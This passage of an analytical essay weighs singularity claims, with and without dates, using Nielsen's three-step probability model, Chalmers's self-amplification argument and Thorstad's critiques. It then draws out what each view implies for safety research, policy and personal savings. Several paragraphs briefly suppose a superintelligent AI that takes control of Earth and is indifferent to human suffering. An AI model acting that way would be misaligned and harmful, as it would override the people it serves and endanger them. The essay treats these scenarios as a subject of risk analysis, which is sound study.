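Ben's problem is less obvious. He extends today's curve well past the arrival of human-level AI, which conflicts with the strong claim about an intelligence explosion, as Yudkowsky noted in his post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ben could consistently reply that AI designers will provide the faster growth in computing power that the 2045 date requires, but the date would then depend on a guess about how much AI will help, which he can't derive from the historical curve.

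### How the claims come apart

Someone can be confident that superintelligence will come without knowing when. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik calls it "nearly inevitable" that digital intelligence will eventually leave biological humans behind, if technological progress doesn't falter. He compares this to ecology, where a species with even a slight advantage tends to displace its competitors. The comparison is loose, because people can decide whether to build their competitor, but it shows why someone might be sure of the eventual outcome and have no view on whether it will happen by 2045.

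People may accept Kurzweil's curves but decline to name a year. In his conversation with Kurzweil, More found the trends compelling but would say only that the singularity would come no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100. He had no way to model how long companies and cultures take to adapt. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became evident in the mid-1990s.

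Believing in a near date doesn't require believing in the law of accelerating returns either. Patel bases his forecast of expert-level AI by 2030 mainly on AI's recent results in mathematics. He could keep that forecast even if he thought progress in medicine, energy and transport was slowing down.

Technology could also improve exponentially without producing superintelligence. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge expected this to lead to nothing beyond more new technology than people could properly absorb. Phones, solar panels and gene sequencing could all become a thousand times cheaper while people remained the most intelligent beings.

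Superintelligence could arrive without humans merging with machines and without benefiting us. More described a version of the singularity, which he associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, where AI accelerates beyond human level and people have "no guaranteed place". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* argues that superintelligent AI would by default be indifferent to our well-being. Tomasik imagines an AI that takes control of Earth, colonises the galaxy and makes fascinating scientific discoveries, but doesn't necessarily care whether weaker creatures suffer.

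Yudkowsky's change of view shows that a person can expect a singularity without welcoming it. According to Thorstad, he founded the Singularity Institute to speed up the singularity, and in 2001 he called reaching it as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life". He later became one of the people most worried about it. He still expected an intelligence explosion, but he had reversed his view of what people should do about it.

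### Nielsen's three probabilities

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, offered a way to put a number on this kind of belief. He split the singularity into three events:

- **A:** people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- **B:** those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people.
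- **C:** this transforms the world so much that it becomes unrecognisable.

B can happen only if A does, and C only if B does. The probability of C is therefore

p(C) = p(C|B) · p(B|A) · p(A)

where p(B|A) means the probability of B if A happens.

Nielsen asked which values a reasonable person could defend, given how little anyone understood about brains or AI, rather than arguing for particular ones. Putting A at 1 per cent would require some deep insight into why computers can't match human thought, while putting it at 99 per cent would require being sure that no unknown obstacle lay ahead and that civilisation wouldn't suffer a major setback within the century. Nielsen thought nobody knew enough to justify either number. He also warned that people are usually too sure of themselves. In a 1960 experiment, people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per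 cent of the time.

| Probability | Outer range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, if A happens | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, if B happens | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| C overall | 0.2% to 73% | 1.2% to 51% |

Nielsen thought even the most sceptical reasonable person would give the singularity a one in 500 chance. He found this striking for an idea that many people laughed at, and thought anyone who gave a lower chance needed a deep and careful argument.

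The one-in-500 figure depends on dividing the story into three steps. If Nielsen had used ten steps and allowed each a probability of 0.1 to 0.9, the range would have run from one in ten billion to 35 per cent. The method is better for finding where two people disagree than for proving that the chance can't be tiny.

It also doesn't measure Ana's belief exactly, because Nielsen's B requires rapid improvement. Ana would still be right if AI took a century to go from human level to far beyond it. Someone could therefore give B a low probability and still think Ana is probably right.

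Nielsen set the low figure for A at 10 per cent in 2011, for a century ending in 2111, and it is now much too low. Even Erdil, one of the more sceptical well-known forecasters, thinks full automation is as likely as not by 2040. Anyone who still holds the 10 per cent figure has to explain why systems that solve famous mathematical problems and lead part of a company's research will fail to reach human level in the next 85 years.

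A defensible low figure today, as a matter of judgement, might be 0.8, with most of the remainder covering the chance of a catastrophe or a lasting ban. If the other two probabilities stay the same, this raises the sceptic's total from 0.2 to 1.6 per cent. The enthusiast's total hardly changes, because the enthusiast already assumed 0.9. In 2011 the enthusiast's estimate was about 365 times the sceptic's, and now it is about 45 times. Most of the remaining disagreement is about B and C. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up AI research makes a very low figure for B somewhat harder to defend.

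### Adding a date

Nielsen's total covers a whole century, so a forecast for 2045 has to be lower unless all the probability falls before that year. If Dan gives C a 30 per cent chance and thinks a third of that chance falls before 2045, his probability for C by 2045 is 10 per cent.

Dan takes the singularity seriously but thinks Ben will probably be wrong. These views are consistent, although a newspaper might call Dan a believer or a sceptic depending on which of his estimates it printed.

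To be 90 per cent sure of C by 2045, Ben has to be at least 90 per cent sure that C will happen at all, which is above the highest total Nielsen considered reasonable. Even if A were 99 per cent certain, Ben would need probabilities of about 95 per cent for both B and C, and would have to place nearly all of the resulting probability before 2045.

### Can anything refute the small-s view?

Even if Ana accepts Chalmers's limit of centuries, nobody alive today is likely to see that limit pass without a singularity, so her critics can reasonably ask what would change her mind.

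Missed dates count a little against anyone who has given probabilities for particular years. Suppose Dan gives C a 30 per cent chance overall, including 10 per cent by 2045. If 2045 passes without C, he should lower his overall probability to about 22 per cent, because 20 of the remaining 90 percentage points still favour C. Ana avoids this small reduction only by refusing to say anything about timing.

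Chalmers's analysis suggests better tests. He sums up the argument as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". Self-amplification is the feedback that makes an ability such as programming grow explosively, correlation means that other abilities grow with it, and manifestation means that people and machines use them. Ana can accept war, bans and reluctance as excuses because they affect only manifestation, but she can't use them to excuse a failure of self-amplification or correlation.

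Suppose AI does nearly all AI research for twenty years, at several rich companies that badly want better AI and keep buying more chips, yet progress is no faster than when people did the work. Ana's main reason for expecting AI to go far beyond us would then have failed under favourable conditions. This would be strong evidence against her view but wouldn't quite refute it, because slow progress could still take AI far beyond us. A ceiling on AI's abilities near human level would refute it.

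Without a deadline, Ana's view could remain technically correct even when it no longer mattered. Suppose each new generation of AI improves on the last, but the gains shrink: the first is 10 per cent, the second is half that, the third is a third of it, and so on. Capability would grow without limit, but AI would need about 600 generations to become twice as capable and about 60 billion billion to become a hundred times as capable. At one generation per second, a hundredfold improvement would take more than a hundred times the age of the universe, and Ana could still say that superintelligence was on its way. She should therefore accept some time limit, such as Chalmers's centuries, even if she has no idea when within that limit superintelligence will arrive.

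If abilities did not grow together, AI might become ever better at writing AI software without getting much better at science, medicine or politics. Chalmers calls how far abilities grow together a "substantive open question", although he suspects that enough of them do to make an intelligence explosion interesting.

METR's findings have already provided one small test of Ana's reasoning. If METR had found that AI made no difference to the speed of Anthropic's research, that would have been evidence against her reasoning, though not conclusive evidence.

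In an interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil recalled his prediction that human-level AI would arrive by the end of 2029, so Ben faces a much clearer test then.

Dated forecasts can also escape refutation if forecasters keep moving the date. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away, implying that it never gets any closer. That doesn't fit Kurzweil well, since he has kept to 2045 since at least 2002, or most current forecasters, whose dates have been moving nearer.

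### Preparing without a date

An intelligence explosion could cure diseases and end poverty, or it could end the human race. Chalmers concludes that if there is "even a small chance" of one, people should think about what form it might take and how to influence it. His argument doesn't depend on a predicted date or on the event being likely. It would apply even if the probability were Nielsen's figure of one in 500, much as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen.

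Preparation is worth doing, though, only if it works on the AI that eventually arrives. Thorstad points out that safety methods for earlier, logic-based expert systems might be largely irrelevant to today's AI, and that methods for today's AI might be just as irrelevant to whatever comes next. If the danger is distant, later generations will also know more and have more money to spend on it. Chalmers's argument therefore justifies some thought now, but it doesn't show how much effort people should divert from other problems.

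That is a serious objection to relying on an undated claim. Suppose a safety programme takes 15 years. It will be ready in 2042 if it starts in 2027, or in 2052 if it starts in 2037. Unless a half-finished programme is useful, the delay matters only if superintelligence arrives between 2042 and 2052. Ana may be certain that superintelligence will come and still not know whether the programme can wait. To decide, she needs a rough probability that it will arrive in those ten years, which is a kind of dated forecast, although she doesn't have to choose a single year as Cara does.

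People can do some useful work without knowing when a singularity will happen, though it would still need to suit the kind of AI that companies end up building. Chalmers suggests trying to shape the values of early AI systems, because they may pass those values on to the systems they design. He also considers AI that answers questions but has no goals of its own. He thinks this could be a useful first step but wouldn't be stable in the long run, since someone would eventually build AI that acts independently. Competition between companies or armies could also lead them to ignore such limits.

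Lawmakers can deal with an unknown date by tying a rule to an event. A rule that takes effect in 2035 will be too late if superintelligence arrives in 2032 and may be pointless if it arrives in 2150. A rule that takes effect once AI can do a company's research without human help will start at the right time in either case, provided regulators can tell when this has happened.

Thorstad discusses one proposal of this kind, the windfall clause, which would oblige technology companies to share profits above a certain level. He thinks passing such clauses would deserve enormous effort today if the singularity hypothesis were true, and that they remain important but less urgent if AI develops more slowly. A company that signs one pays nothing until its profits pass that level, so signing early costs it little. But campaigners and lawmakers have limited time, and whether they should spend it on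 these clauses depends partly on how soon the windfall is likely to come.

The speed of the transition can matter more than its date when people decide whom to persuade. Tomasik argues that if a few developers will control the outcome, people who want to influence it should focus on those developers and their leaders. If AI spreads gradually through society, laws, institutions and people outside the field will matter more. Ana's view leaves both possibilities open, so she has a reason to support some work aimed at developers and some aimed at wider society.

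### Plans that need a date

Cara has stronger reasons to hurry than Ana. If superintelligence arrives by 2035, a 15-year research programme is nearly useless, so she should fund work that people can finish in a few years. She might advise a student to start work on AI safety now instead of spending five years on a doctorate. If the student follows that advice and superintelligence arrives in 2070, the student will have missed some training, and the field will have lost some of its slower, deeper research.

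More told Kurzweil that their different expectations could affect whether it made sense to save heavily or to spend almost everything before growth rose sharply. Suppose a 40-year-old in 2026 saves $5,000 a year and earns 5 per cent interest after inflation. By 65 she will have about $239,000. If she instead spends the money because she expects abundance in 2045, and starts saving only when it doesn't come, she will have about $34,000.

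A believer who spends all her savings because she expects a singularity in 2045 is making a sensible choice only if the date is right and the benefits reach people who own nothing. Thorstad notes that without intervention, a few companies could take most of the gains from AI, while workers might no longer earn enough to live on. People with savings would then be better off than people without them.

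Someone who believes Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing could take a similar gamble. He now expects that by around 2032 medicine will add at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes (Gefen, 2026, *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*). Scientists are far from convinced. Most of the relevant research is still in cells, animals or early human studies, and much of it targets particular diseases rather than ageing in general.

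Suppose a man's doctors expect him to live until 2036. If Kurzweil is right, he needs to survive only six more years, until 2032, to have a chance of living for decades. If the breakthrough comes ten years late, he will probably die first. Exercise will help him either way, but an expensive treatment meant only to get him to 2032 is worth much less if the date is wrong. More complained in 2002 that a "distressing number" of people who hoped for very long lives apparently didn't exercise or eat well, because they trusted that medicine would cure ageing in time. He feared that belief in a fixed date, especially an inevitable one, would encourage such passivity. Kurzweil said he disliked this passivity too.

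Cryonics, which means freezing people in the hope that later technology can revive them, is less sensitive to the exact year but still depends on the length of the wait. Thorstad observes that the longer a singularity takes, the more likely the preservation is to fail or the company is to close. If a company has a 1 per cent chance of closing each year, it has an 82 per cent chance of lasting 20 years but only a 13 per cent chance of lasting 200. Ana's view allows for either wait, so she can't use it to judge whether the service is worth buying.

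Governments could make the same mistake as the 40-year-old on a larger scale. Kurzweil has written that pollution, hunger and poverty will end after the Singularity, so a government that was sure it would come in 2045 might leave those problems for AI to solve. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson wrote that people still need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change even if superintelligent AI is possible within a century. Ana can agree with him, because a solution that might arrive in 2030 or 2200 doesn't help someone who is hungry now.
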